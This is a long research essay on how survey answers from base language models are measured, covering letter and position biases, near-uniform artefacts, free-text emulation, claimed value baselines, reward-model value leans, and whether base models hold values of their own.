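In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner tested whether answers obtained this way depend on the content of the questions at all. They used the same letter method on 43 models, including base versions of GPT-2, GPT-3, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Their 25 questions came from the American Community Survey, an annual US Census Bureau survey that asks mostly factual questions. The 2019 data cover about 3.2 million people.

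People's answers are evenly split on some of these questions and lopsided on others. For example, about half the population is male, but only a few percent of people gave birth in the past year. The base models' answers hardly reflected such differences. How evenly a model spread its probability across the answer choices depended much more on the model than on the question.

Much of this came from a preference for the letter A. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues defined A-bias as the average probability of "A" over all orders of the options, minus 1/k, where k is the number of options. A model that responds only to content has an A-bias of zero, because each option is labelled A equally often. Every model they tested had a substantial A-bias, and models with up to a few billion parameters nearly always favoured A. Tuned models had about as much A-bias as base models.

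In one illustration, the question is whether a person has given birth in the past 12 months. With "Yes" as option A, the model gives A a probability of 0.82 and B 0.11. With "No" as option A, it gives A 0.80 and B 0.15. When each pair is rescaled to add up to 100%, "Yes" gets 88% in the first order and 16% in the second. The average is 52%, which would mean that about half the population had given birth in the past year.

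In an earlier, 2023 version of the paper, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues looked for the source of the bias. "A" and "I" are both common English words that often begin sentences, and when the researchers relabelled option B as I, the small models switched their preference to I. In these cases the models were evidently predicting a frequent word rather than a respondent's choice. Labels of similar frequency, such as R, S and N, somewhat reduced the preference for particular letters, but the models then favoured particular positions in the list more strongly.

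Averaging over every possible order of the options removes both biases. After this correction, the base models' answers were spread almost evenly over the options on all 25 questions, whatever the model's size. Telling the model that the question came from the American Community Survey, or printing the exchange as an interview, made little difference as long as the lettered options stayed in the prompt. Tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, but mostly didn't get closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

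In the 2023 version, models also filled in whole questionnaires, with earlier answers kept in the context for later questions. A classifier then predicted whether each completed questionnaire came from a model or from the census. For every model with up to 70 billion parameters, it was right at least 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An accuracy of 97% means that the total variation distance between the two sets of questionnaires is at least 0.94, so they hardly overlap.

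Recent base models can still choose an answer by its position in the list. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (October 2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues used OpinionQA questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, have different majority answers. They numbered the options and recorded the number to which each model gave the highest probability. The base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set. Liu and colleagues concluded that such outputs give no information about values and left them out of their analysis.

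This result could occur even if the models spread their probability almost evenly across the options, because only the most probable option was recorded. A model that gives four options probabilities of 0.27, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.24 would be recorded as choosing the first every time. The result also doesn't show that the models are unable to give political answers, since versions of the same Llama model did so after fine-tuning on lists of majority answers. Those versions sided with the Democrats on between 0% and 99% of the questions where they sided with either party, depending on the share of Democratic answers in the training examples.

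### Why evenly divided groups look closest

Suppose a model spreads its probability evenly on every question, because it has no information about the answer or because a researcher has averaged over the order of the options. Three invented groups say how much they trust the police, and the last column gives each group's OpinionQA score with this model:

| Group | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all | Score |
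|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Trusting | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Distrustful | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

When a model spreads its answers evenly across the options, the score measures only how evenly a group is divided. The trusting and distrustful groups therefore get the same score, despite holding opposite opinions. The divided group ranks first by a wide margin, even though the model's answers reflect no information about the police or any of these people.

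A model's preference for the letter A adds a second error. If the model gives 0.40 to the first option and 0.20 to each other option, the trusting group's score rises to 0.80 and the distrustful group's falls to 0.60. Reversing the order of the options swaps these two scores. The divided group scores highest either way, so checking several orders can't reveal that its lead is an artefact. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the options in other orders, and their conclusions held.

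Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in the Pew data. People with low incomes have the most evenly spread answers of the income groups, as do moderates among the political groups and Protestants and Catholics among the religious ones. Santurkar and colleagues had named these groups as the best matches. They had named people over 65 and widowed people as the worst, and those groups have the least evenly spread answers for age and marital status. In the 2023 version, which left out OpenAI's models on these questions because of cost, every model tested was closer to an even spread than to any of the groups.

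Two details in the OpinionQA results suggest that the base models' answers were close to random. The smallest model, ada, had the highest scores for every income group and every political group, although it has 350 million parameters and davinci has 175 billion. This would be strange if the score measured how much a model had learned about people. The base models also gave the option of refusing to answer between 13% and 21% of the probability, while only about 1.5% of the public refused. Someone who picked at random among four answers and a refusal would refuse 20% of the time.

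The artefact explains the results for tuned models less well. A model that puts 0.99 probability on one option does not spread its answers evenly. The scores of text-davinci-003 for the youngest and oldest age groups also differ by only 0.002. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that the reported shift towards liberal and wealthy people could also come from biases towards options in certain positions or with certain letters. On the Pew questions, three large tuned Llama models departed from the usual link between a group's score and how evenly its answers are spread, but they followed it again when their answers were averaged over different orders of the options.

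The mixture account should perhaps predict an even spread here. A base model has probably seen far more lettered questions in exams than in opinion polls, and exam writers put the right answer beside each letter about equally often. If the next letter most likely comes from an answer key, and the question has no right answer, the model should give each option a similar probability. On this reading, the OpinionQA prompt makes a survey respondent an unlikely source of the answer, so the result is weak evidence about which respondents the model would imitate if it were imitating one.

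### Answers in free text

Leaving out the answer options avoids both the option letters and the resemblance to an exam. Grief-Albert and colleagues did this in August 2026 with the interview transcripts described in the opening section. They distinguished estimation, in which a model directly gives the share of respondents choosing each answer, from emulation, in which it answers many times as a respondent and the researcher counts the answers. They compared three base models with their assistant versions on 59 Pew questions about the economy.

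Each model faced seven conditions. In one, the participant stated no trait, and the comparison was with the American public. In the others, the participant stated one of the six traits listed earlier, such as being a Democrat, and the comparison was with that group. The table gives the average error over the seven conditions as total variation distance (TVD) and Wasserstein distance (W):

| Model | Emulation, TVD | Emulation, W | Estimation, TVD | Estimation, W |
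|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.263 | 0.457 | 0.236 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3 14B, assistant | 0.458 | 0.703 | 0.213 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.415 | 0.278 | 0.605 |
| Olmo 3 7B, assistant | 0.372 | 0.573 | 0.285 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.443 | 0.223 | 0.460 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, assistant | 0.427 | 0.643 | 0.185 | 0.347 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.142 | 0.267 |
| Even spread | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

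In emulation, the base models were closer to people than their assistants were in every condition and on both measures. Grief-Albert and colleagues attribute this to the assistants' lack of variety. The assistants' answers to a question were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another, measured by shared pairs of words. In estimation, the assistants usually did better, but the two 7B models were about equal.

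The base models beat an even spread in 20 of 21 comparisons (three models in seven conditions) on Wasserstein distance, but in 11 of 21 on total variation distance. The one loss on Wasserstein distance was Qwen's, which lost narrowly for very conservative people (0.503 against 0.498).

The measures disagree because a base model often puts too much probability on an option next to the right one. For example, if 40% of the public answer "A great deal", 40% "A fair amount", 15% "Not too much" and 5% "Not at all", an even spread across the four options has a total variation distance of 0.30 from the public's answers. A model that gives the options 0.10, 0.70, 0.15 and 0.05 has the same distance, because it has moved 0.30 from the first option to the second. The Wasserstein distance, however, is 0.65 for the even spread and 0.30 for the model.

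With no trait stated, the three base models were at total variation distances of 0.237, 0.236 and 0.253 from the public, against 0.251 for an even spread across the answer options. On that measure, they did little or no better than a guess made without knowing the public's views, but on Wasserstein distance they were 27% to 29% better than the even spread. Sampling error puts the models at a slight disadvantage, since an even spread has none. With about 80 usable answers per question, even a perfect simulation would be about 0.07 from the public by chance.

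An even spread is also easy to beat. If people tend to prefer one end of the scale, a guess that always leans that way would beat it without any knowledge of the question. The judge model was also instructed not to infer a stronger answer than the text stated. This may have helped by sending vague replies to the moderate options, where a mistake adds little to the Wasserstein distance. When both the judge and the human annotator assigned an option, they agreed 81% of the time.

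Still, the near-uniform artefact can't explain these results. An even spread of answers is further from the Democrats in the survey (0.325) than from the Republicans (0.250), so models that answered almost at random would match Republicans better. The base models instead matched Democrats better. Their "Democratic" participants were 0.237 to 0.260 from real Democrats, while their "Republican" ones were 0.276 to 0.299 from real Republicans. The models also kept about 70% of the differences between groups, whereas random answers would have kept none.

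The base models beat an even spread of answers on total variation distance 11 times, all in the conditions without a stated trait or those for Democrats, very liberal people, Protestants and the upper-income group. They won every time for Democrats and very liberal people and never for Republicans or very conservative people. Most of this apparent political tilt arises because an even spread is easier to beat when a group's answers are lopsided than when the group is divided. Counting wins therefore favours lopsided groups, while the OpinionQA score favours divided ones. The models' errors differ by only 0.03 to 0.04 between the parties. That gap could reflect the training corpora, since Ceron and colleagues found somewhat more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in Olmo 3's, but 59 questions about the economy are weak evidence for this.

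The format of the question seems to matter more than the model. Qwen3 14B was close to an even spread when Grief-Albert and colleagues read its answers from the option letters. But when it answered in free text, it did better than an even spread in six of seven conditions on Wasserstein distance and in four on total variation distance.

Even when a prompt lists the answer options, the details of its format may matter. The base model Qwen3 8B did fairly well when the options were lettered and the prompt ended with "My choice is Letter:", but Liu and colleagues found that it nearly always picked the first option when the options were numbered.

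The study is limited to a 2019 survey, questions on one subject, and base models with at most 32 billion parameters. Grief-Albert and colleagues also compared participants without a stated trait only with the public as a whole. The study therefore shows that base models can produce answers somewhat like the public's, but not whether these participants' answers are closer to, say, those of Democrats or Republicans.

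### Who appears when a base model introduces itself

Another approach is to ask the model who is speaking. Moon and colleagues did this with prompts such as "Tell me about yourself", which name no trait, and used the resulting life stories to have a model answer as a particular person. In one example, the narrator is a 30-year-old white man from Clarksville, Tennessee, who was homeschooled, has never had a job and has no friends. Asked afterwards about household income, the model answers as this man and chooses $10,000 to under $20,000.

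To estimate how common such narrators are, a researcher needs thousands of stories and a way to count. The software platform *Anamnesis* provides 34,907 stories with an estimate of each narrator's traits. A language model reads each story and assigns a probability to every category, and a category's share of the pool is its average probability across the stories. If three narrators have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 of being women, the pool is estimated to be 53% female. According to the platform's documentation, these figures are neither self-reported nor estimates of a real population.

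Comparing such shares with census figures would be informative, but a mismatch could have several causes. Here too, people who write more have more weight. If 20% of adults were over 65 and each of them had written half as many online introductions as a younger adult, they would make up only 11% of the narrators. The language model that assigns the traits can also make errors when a story doesn't mention a trait, for instance by guessing that a nurse is a woman.

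The way researchers produce the stories can also change which narrators appear. In Kang's dissertation, the longer life stories come from interviews with several questions, and an instruction-tuned model rejects answers that fail its consistency checks. If it rejects rambling or contradictory narrators more often than others, they will make up a smaller share of the remaining pool than of the base model's original output.

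Some indirect evidence suggests that the narrators don't match the American population. When each life story could be used for only one respondent, the simulated answers were 1% to 14% further from the public's than with greedy matching, which lets respondents share a story. This was true of both base models on all three Pew surveys that Kang reports. Kang attributes it partly to the limited number of narrators, which means some respondents are matched with a story that fits them badly. A pool with too few narrators of some kinds would have this effect, but so would a pool that was too small overall.

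Some groups are also harder to simulate than others even when the prompt states their traits. On the survey about food and medicine (Kang dates it to 2016, but Pew ran it in 2018), the answers of Llama 3 70B with life stories were at a Wasserstein distance of 0.200 from those of people aged 18 to 49, 0.242 from those of people aged 50 to 64 and 0.303 from those of people over 65. The model was closer to men (0.213) than to women (0.263), and closer to white respondents (0.233) than to others (0.311). It was also closer to people with at least some college education (0.212) than to those without (0.248), the opposite of the OpinionQA ranking. Shorter descriptions of the respondents gave the same order for age.

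Kang interprets the age pattern as a lean towards younger people. It could also be another case of the near-uniform artefact, because these questions had printed options and people over 65 tend to spread their answers least evenly. The human figures are also noisier for smaller groups. Two random halves of the respondents over 65 were 0.102 apart, compared with 0.077 for the youngest group, but this noise explains only part of the age pattern.

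### What a default population could mean

A prompt that names no group still gives a lot of evidence about who might be speaking. The transcripts of Grief-Albert and colleagues are in English, contain an interviewer and a participant, and cover topics such as household finances, so the speaker is likely to be an adult in a research interview rather than a teenager on a gaming forum. The OpinionQA prompt suggests a questionnaire or a test. "Tell me about yourself" suggests someone willing to talk about their life. Each prompt gives different weights to the possible authors, so each has its own default population.

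Which people a base model resembles also depends on the subject of the question. Tam's base model wrote as a conservative on health insurance and as a progressive on abortion, although neither prompt named a party. Santurkar and colleagues measured a similar effect across 23 topics. For each trait, such as income or religion, they counted the topics on which the group that best matched the model was also its best match overall. For the four base models, the two groups were the same on 56% to 62% of topics. The near-uniform artefact may explain part of this inconsistency, because the most evenly divided group also changes from topic to topic.

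One could try to define a single default by averaging over contexts:

p(u | q) = Σ w(c) · p(u | c, q), with the sum running over the contexts c

Here q is the survey question, and w(c) is the weight of a context. Suppose a model agrees with a statement 50% of the time in a lettered questionnaire, 35% in an interview and 70% in a letter to a newspaper. With equal weights, the default is 52% agreement. If interviews count for 60% and the other two for 20% each, it is 45%. The model doesn't determine these weights. A researcher might weight each context by its frequency in the corpus, but the result would describe the texts that developers collected, including advertisements and answer keys, rather than a population of people.

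Researchers can answer the narrower question of which real group's answers are closest to the model's in one stated context. A fair test would compare the model's free-text answers in that context with each group's, and check whether a model that answered at random would also come closest to the same group. For the interview transcripts about the economy, the first step would be to compare the participants who state no trait with Democrats, Republicans and the other groups separately, using the answers that Grief-Albert and colleagues have already collected.

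## Whether a base model has values of its own

People often speak of "the base model's values", although the same base model can write as a conservative in one context and as a progressive in the next. The phrase can mean at least four things. Take the three contexts from the end of the last section, and suppose we also knew how often real people agree with the statement in each. With invented figures:

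| Context | Model agrees | People agree |
|---|---|---|
| Lettered questionnaire | 50% | 45% |
| Interview | 35% | 30% |
| Letter to a newspaper | 70% | 65% |

A researcher who only interviews the model would report 35% as its value. Averaging the three contexts with equal weights would give 52%. A researcher could also report the whole column, extended to every possible context, instead of a single figure. The last candidate is how far the model's answer is above people's, which is five points whoever is speaking, even though the answer itself changes.

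Any model has values in the first three senses, because those senses only describe its answers in different ways. Whether a model has values that stay the same across contexts is an empirical question. That sense comes closest to what we mean by a person's values.

### The empty prompt as a baseline

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 242 questions from the World Values Survey to 106 models. They placed each question in 625 different backgrounds, which varied economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy over five levels each. From the answers they calculated scores for the ten basic values in Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, such as power, tradition and benevolence. They then split each model's scores v into parts:

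v = v_P + Δv_E + Δv_C + ε

The baseline v_P comes from answers the model gives with an empty system prompt. The system prompt normally contains the instructions an assistant receives before the user's message. Δv_E is the shift caused by a background, Δv_C is the shift caused by having the model reason in writing before answering, and ε is the remainder. Zhang and colleagues call v_P the model's intrinsic value baseline and conclude that language models have a value system.

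Any context could serve as the baseline in the equation, so the equation gives no reason to call this one intrinsic. Suppose a model scores 0.5 on power with an empty prompt, 0.7 with a background about hierarchy and 0.4 with one about poverty. If the empty prompt is the baseline, hierarchy adds 0.2 and poverty subtracts 0.1. The data fit equally well with hierarchy as the baseline, which makes the model's "intrinsic" score 0.7 and the empty prompt an outside influence that lowers it by 0.2.

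There is at least a practical reason to prefer an empty system prompt for an assistant, since the model then answers as the assistant persona, the character most users meet. A base model has no such default speaker, and even with an empty system prompt its context is still a survey question with a response scale. In that format, base models have tended to spread their answers evenly or favour the first option.

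A model that spreads its probability evenly across the options, or one that always picks the first option, can look as if it has values. On questions about importance, the study scores "Very important" as 1, "Rather important" as 0.66, "Not very important" as 0.33 and "Not at all important" as 0. The first model would score about 0.5 on every such question, and the second would score 1. Both would keep the same profile in all 625 backgrounds without having any opinions.

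It is also unclear how well the scores measure the values they are named after. Five language models labeled each question by vote with the values it concerns. All five linked the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, but benevolence seems a better fit, since in Schwartz's theory it means caring for people close to oneself. Part of the case for a stable core comes from a test in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predicted the emoji in a tweet. They often repeated the same wrong answer, which shows a repeatable error rather than a preference.

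Zhang and colleagues found that most models were further from the population of the closest country than any two countries were from each other. Of the 21 models they list in detail, 11 gave less varied answers than the people of any country. They call this "value crystallization" and attribute it partly to the compression of training text. But in their comparison, the base versions of Bloom, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 had more scattered profiles than the instruction-tuned versions, so post-training must account for at least some of the concentration. An assistant's profile can still change a lot with prompting. A single prompt written to shift its values raised the power score of Qwen2.5 7B from 0.44 to 0.85.

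Zhang and colleagues also argue that a model should count as a population rather than an individual, which fits the mixture account. If they are right, the average of a model's answers is not a set of values that somebody holds, just as 58% agreement in a survey is not one person's opinion.

Averaging over all 625 backgrounds would avoid relying on a single context, but the average depends on which backgrounds are on the list. This list gives equal weight to every level of hardship, risk and hierarchy. Adding the conversations about jokes and the C++ files that Kovač and colleagues used could change the average. As the example of taxes and hospitals showed, taking a mixed population's majority answer to each question can also produce a set of opinions that none of its members holds.

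### The whole mapping from contexts to answers

The model's parameters determine an answer distribution for every context, so the complete mapping from contexts to distributions is defined without any choice by the researcher. This mapping is the most accurate description of what a base model does, but it is not a position on anything. Similarly, a list of every part an actor can play would not show how the actor votes.

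The choice of contexts also returns as soon as one compares two mappings. A natural measure of the difference is

D = Σ w(c) · TV(p₁(· | c), p₂(· | c)), with the sum running over the contexts c

where TV is total variation distance and w(c) is again the weight of context c. Two models might agree in interviews and differ in newspaper letters, so different weights would make them look more or less alike. Taking the largest distance in any context would avoid the weights, but a single odd prompt could then decide the result.

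### What might stay constant

A base model is unlikely to give exactly the same answer in every context. Even the opinion that cruelty is wrong has to change when a villain is speaking, or the model would predict novels badly. It could still have a constant lean, such as the five points in the table, which shifts every speaker's answers in the same direction from where they should be.

Training works against such a lean only weakly. If 58% of the passages in a context agree and the model predicts 63%, its average loss is 0.686, compared with 0.680 if it had predicted 58%. An error this small could easily persist in a context that is rare in the corpus.

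A lean must also concern the content of a question to count as a value. Base models prefer the answer labeled A across many questions, but that preference is for the label, so it doesn't make sense to call it a value.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that base models lean toward particular values. A reward model is a program that scores an assistant's possible replies during post-training. Developers usually make one by further training an existing language model on pairs of replies that people have compared. In earlier work, the team had used reward models to score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom", even though the same developer had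 trained both on the same comparisons.

Psychologists use "agency" for concerns about achieving one's own goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", and "communion" for concerns about relationships, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". When ten leading reward models ranked words as answers to what the greatest thing is, those built on Llama ranked agency words higher, and those built on Gemma ranked communion words higher.

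Christian and colleagues then looked for the difference in the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They used 27 wordings of the question about the best thing and 27 of a question about the worst thing. After each prompt, they ranked 82 nouns found in both models' vocabularies by probability, then took the median rank of the agency nouns and of the communion nouns. For the best thing, agency nouns ranked higher in the Llama base model than in the Gemma one, and communion nouns ranked higher in the Gemma model. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed.

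This reversal is the most convincing part of the result. If Llama ranked "freedom" higher only because the word is more common in its training text, it should also rank it higher as the worst thing. Unlike the preference for the letter A, the difference depends on what the question means.

The evidence from base models is still narrow. The statistical test, F(1, 208) = 43.2, uses 216 median ranks from 54 prompts, two kinds of noun and two models. It shows that the pattern holds when the wording changes slightly, but it covers only one base model from each family, and every prompt is a version of one of two questions. Ranks also don't measure how probable the words are. The nouns were in lower case, while a one-word answer often starts with a capital letter, so all 82 nouns together may have received very little of the probability.

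The comparison with more models covers only instruction-tuned versions. In every one of 21 pairs of models with up to 70 billion parameters, the Llama model favoured "Freedom" over "Love" relative to the Gemma model, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from the two small instruction-tuned versions, using identical data. In one run the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. The lean is therefore fairly durable, though these runs don't show how much of it came from base training and how much from instruction tuning.

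The paper also describes the difference between two models as a reward. Leaving out constants, it is

r(x, y) = log [π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)]

where π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities the two models give to answer y after prompt x. Training the first model to earn this reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from its starting point, would turn it into the second. From Gemma to Llama, "Freedom" earns a high reward and "Love" a low one. This makes it sound as if Llama were pursuing freedom. But the formula works for almost any pair of models, including one trained on cookbooks and one trained on contracts, so it is no evidence that either of them has a goal.

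### Different authors or a general lean

On the mixture account, the two base models might differ only in the weight they give each type of author who could be answering. Suppose that one type of author names an agency word 70% of the time and another type 20% of the time, and that both models have learned these rates. If Llama gives the first type a weight of 0.6, it names an agency word 50% of the time. If Gemma gives that type a weight of 0.3, it does so 35% of the time. Differences between the two training corpora could produce these weights without either model adding a preference of its own.

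Alternatively, Gemma might give agency words lower odds whoever is speaking. Binding both models to the same speaker would distinguish the two explanations. In the table, each life story is 100 times as likely to come from one type of author as from the other. The last column assumes that Gemma lowers the odds of an agency word by a factor of 1.86 for every speaker.

| Context | Llama | Gemma, if only the weights differ | Gemma, if it has a general lean |
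|---|---|---|---|
| No speaker named | 50% | 35% | 35% |
| Life story of the first type | 70% | 69% | 55% |
| Life story of the second type | 21% | 20% | 12% |

If only the weights differ, a clear enough life story makes the gap almost disappear, but a general lean remains even with the life story. Christian and colleagues' prompts name no speaker, as in the first row, so their result fits both explanations.

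A real test would need many kinds of speaker. If Gemma chose fewer agency words than Llama for nurses but more for soldiers, the models would have learned different things about nurses and soldiers, and neither would have a general lean. The test would also need answers from real people with similar life stories, because otherwise we couldn't tell which model was wrong. As with any test of the mixture account, researchers would have to fix the types of author beforehand, because they could otherwise explain any lean by dividing authors into ever finer types.

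Another approach uses a context in which nobody's opinion should affect the next word. Marks and colleagues wrote messages in which a user tosses a coin to decide which of two tasks to set, and cut the text off at "it came up". In one version, heads meant a math problem about dice and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, it gave much more probability to the result that led to a task it prefers as an assistant. Its base model typically gave each result about 50%.

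This is evidence against one kind of lean in that base model. However, the tasks came from a list of the assistant's likes and dislikes, and a base model might lean in another direction. The same method could test Llama and Gemma, using a coin flip that decides whether someone starts a company or moves closer to their family.

### Values that belong to characters

Marks and colleagues avoid attributing values to the model. The base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job. The model wrote that David secretly wanted the job himself and gave her a lukewarm reference. Linda's ambition conflicts with David's, and the story may also imply an author who disapproves of what David did. Attributing all of these values to the model would give it contradictory preferences about whether Linda should get the job.

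In a note on terminology, Marks and colleagues say that it may be "fraught" to attribute beliefs, goals or values to a language model, but sensible to attribute them to characters in its stories, since what a character wants helps us predict what the character will do next. The note sets a convention for using these terms and doesn't prove that a model can't have values. The same essay later describes several views on whether a model has goals apart from those of its characters. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs characters and has no goals of its own, which the essay describes as the usual view of base models. At the other, it is an alien creature that plays its characters for its own purposes. A footnote mentions the view that even a base model is such a creature, and sets it aside.

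One possibility in between is that a model might favour certain turns of a story without any character wanting them. If loyalty led to good outcomes more often in a base model's stories than in comparable human ones, the model would have something like a general lean towards loyalty, even if no character valued it.

If values belong to characters, a survey of a base model measures how often different characters appear and what each of them thinks. When those frequencies match the training text, they show only what the text is like, so they don't reveal the model's values in the way a novelist's choice of characters might reveal the novelist's. They become interesting as evidence about the model when they differ from the training text.

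### The model, the conversation or the persona

Philosophers who think that language models may have attitudes disagree about what has them. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to a thread of conversation, not to the abstract model, and that this entity has "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, summarise his reasons for ruling out the model: it is a mathematical function that need not be running anywhere, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently across contexts to have a coherent character. The third reason is especially strong for base models.

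Beckmann and Butlin also discuss views that tie a mind to a persona. On one view, a mind is a stretch of conversation with a single persona, so a new persona means a new mind. On another, all appearances of one persona in one model belong to the same mind, even in separate conversations. They cite an experiment by Gilg and colleagues, who found an internal signal for how much a task appeals to the model. In the default assistant, the signal was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email. When the model took on an evil persona, the signal became strong for phishing. The preference apparently belonged to the persona rather than to the model as a whole.

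These arguments apply only partly to base models. Beckmann and Butlin use the word "persona" only for a stable profile that can recur, such as the helpful assistant. The speaker of one unfinished sentence about health insurance may not last long enough to count as one. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) also points out that a signal that controls a trait does not show where a mind begins and ends.

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that a character arises within a conversation that a user and one or more models keep going together. If so, the researcher who wrote a survey interview would be partly responsible for the character that answers it.

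Other work leaves more room for a model to have attitudes of its own. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) distinguish representing the world from wanting something. They think the case for representation is strong, and some of their evidence comes from models trained only to predict. The training data for one such model contained only lists of moves in the board game Othello, yet a simple classifier could identify what was on each square from the model's internal state, with an error rate of 1.7%. A base model could therefore represent many facts about the world without preferring any state of it.

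The case that base models have desires is weaker. On a common philosophical account, desiring something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the instability of models' answers perhaps the most serious threat to attributing desires to them, and they suggest two replies. Each session might be a separate agent with its own desires, in which case the values would belong to the session and not to the model. Or the changing answers might all serve one hidden goal, such as pleasing the user. But base models are not trained to please users. Their most plausible constant aim would be to predict text, which doesn't favour any particular answer about health insurance.

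*AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that many accounts of belief and desire apply to language agents, systems that use a language model to decide what to do. A base model that only fills in a questionnaire is not a language agent, although it could be part of one.

### People depend on context too

People's answers also change with the wording and order of questions, and we still say that people have values. In 1992, the political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued that most people have a collection of considerations, many of them conflicting, rather than a finished opinion on every issue. On this account, people answer from the considerations that the question happens to bring to mind. The same person may oppose more spending on hospitals after thinking about their tax bill and support it after visiting a sick friend.

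In its simplest form, with one consideration deciding each answer, this has the same mathematics as a mixture over authors:

p(yes | c) = Σ p(yes | k) · p(k | c), with the sum running over the considerations k

A person with mixed feelings draws on several considerations, much as a model can mix the views of several authors, and context changes how much each one counts. The person and the model can therefore give the same answers as each other, however often the question is reworded. Zhang and colleagues draw a similar parallel between the effects of the backgrounds they used and framing effects in people. Dependence on context therefore does not by itself show that base models have no values.

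Context can change a base model's answer more than it can change most people's. A person's considerations come from one life, and many of them come up again when the person is next asked. In the survey repeated after ten days, people rarely changed sides. A base model always gives the same probabilities for the same text, but changing a few words can turn its speaker from an opponent of public health insurance into a civil liberties organisation.

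A speechwriter can similarly choose to argue for either party, but we can ask them afterwards what they think. A base model can't answer for itself, because asking what it really thinks only adds a sentence to the context, and the model continues with whatever a person would say after that question.

People can also remember what they said and change their minds when given a reason. A base model's parameters stay the same when it answers, and it starts each new text with no trace of the last. This difference is smaller than it looks because, as Goldstein and Levinstein note, a model can take in new information within one context, and people forget many of their beliefs. Someone with severe amnesia can still have values if they would make similar choices again, since having values depends more on lasting dispositions than on memory.

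The largest difference between a person and a base model may be how their answers connect to action. Someone who says they support a higher tax may vote for it and then have to pay it, so we can compare their answer with their conduct. Nothing happens to a base model as a result of its answer. Goldstein and Levinstein reply to part of this by pointing out that writing is also a form of action. They cite bargaining games in which GPT-4 accepted a smaller share after first playing the side that makes the offer. GPT-4 in these games was a trained assistant, but a base model can also continue the transcript of a bargaining game.

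A researcher could ask a base model whether people should share money equally, then have it divide some. If its offers matched its stated opinion only within the same text, the consistency would belong to the speaker in that text. If one base model made more generous offers than another for every kind of speaker, including selfish ones, that would be better evidence that the model has a value of its own.

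## What a comparison with a trained assistant measures

Suppose a base model agrees with a statement 58% of the time, and the assistant that developers made from it agrees 40% of the time. Post-training can produce this drop without turning the model against the statement. In the example of the three groups, the 58% comes from authors who agree at rates of 80%, 40% and 30%. If the assistant answers like a member of the second group, it agrees 40% of the time, even though no group's rate has changed.

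The base model's figure may describe a range of speakers, while the assistant's describes mainly one character. The difference between the figures can therefore reflect a change of speaker as well as a change of view. Similarly, a pollster who interviewed a whole town in May and only its doctor in June could not conclude from different results that the town had changed its mind.

### Changed weights and changed rates

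Demographers often compare averages over populations with different make-ups. One country can have a higher death rate than another because its death rates are higher at each age, or because more of its people are old. Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for separating the two in 1955. *The groupwise decomposition* (Paglino 2026) summarises it as splitting the difference between two crude death rates into differences in the death rates at each age and differences in age composition.

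Riffe, Tursun-zade and Trias Llimós (2024), in *Arriaga meets Kitagawa. Life expectancy decomposition with population subgroups*, restate her formulas, which work for any weighted average. Let w be a group's author weight and r its agreement rate, with 1 for the base model and 2 for the assistant:

part from weights = Σ (w₂ − w₁) · (r₁ + r₂)/2

part from rates = Σ (r₂ − r₁) · (w₁ + w₂)/2

Both sums run over the groups, and the two parts add up to the whole difference. Riffe and colleagues applied the method to the gap in life expectancy at age 35 between Spanish women and men. Women lived longer at every level of education, which accounts for 5.15 years of the gap. A larger share of women had degrees (50% against 38% of men), but this adds only about 0.2 years.

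The table shows three invented assistants, all made from the base model that agrees 58% of the time. Each assistant agrees 40% of the time.

| What changed | Weights | Agreement rates | Part from weights | Part from rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 80%, 40%, 30% | – | – |
| Only the weights | 0, 1, 0 | 80%, 40%, 30% | −18 points | 0 |
| Only the rates | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 60%, 20%, 20% | 0 | −18 points |
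| Both | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 70%, 35%, 25% | −11.25 points | −6.75 points |

The totals alone, 58% and 40%, don't show which of these happened. Equal totals wouldn't show what changed either. If an assistant expressed only the second group's view, and post-training had raised that group's agreement from 40% to 58%, its total would match the base model's. The change in weights would have lowered agreement by 11.7 points, and the change in rates would have raised it by the same amount.

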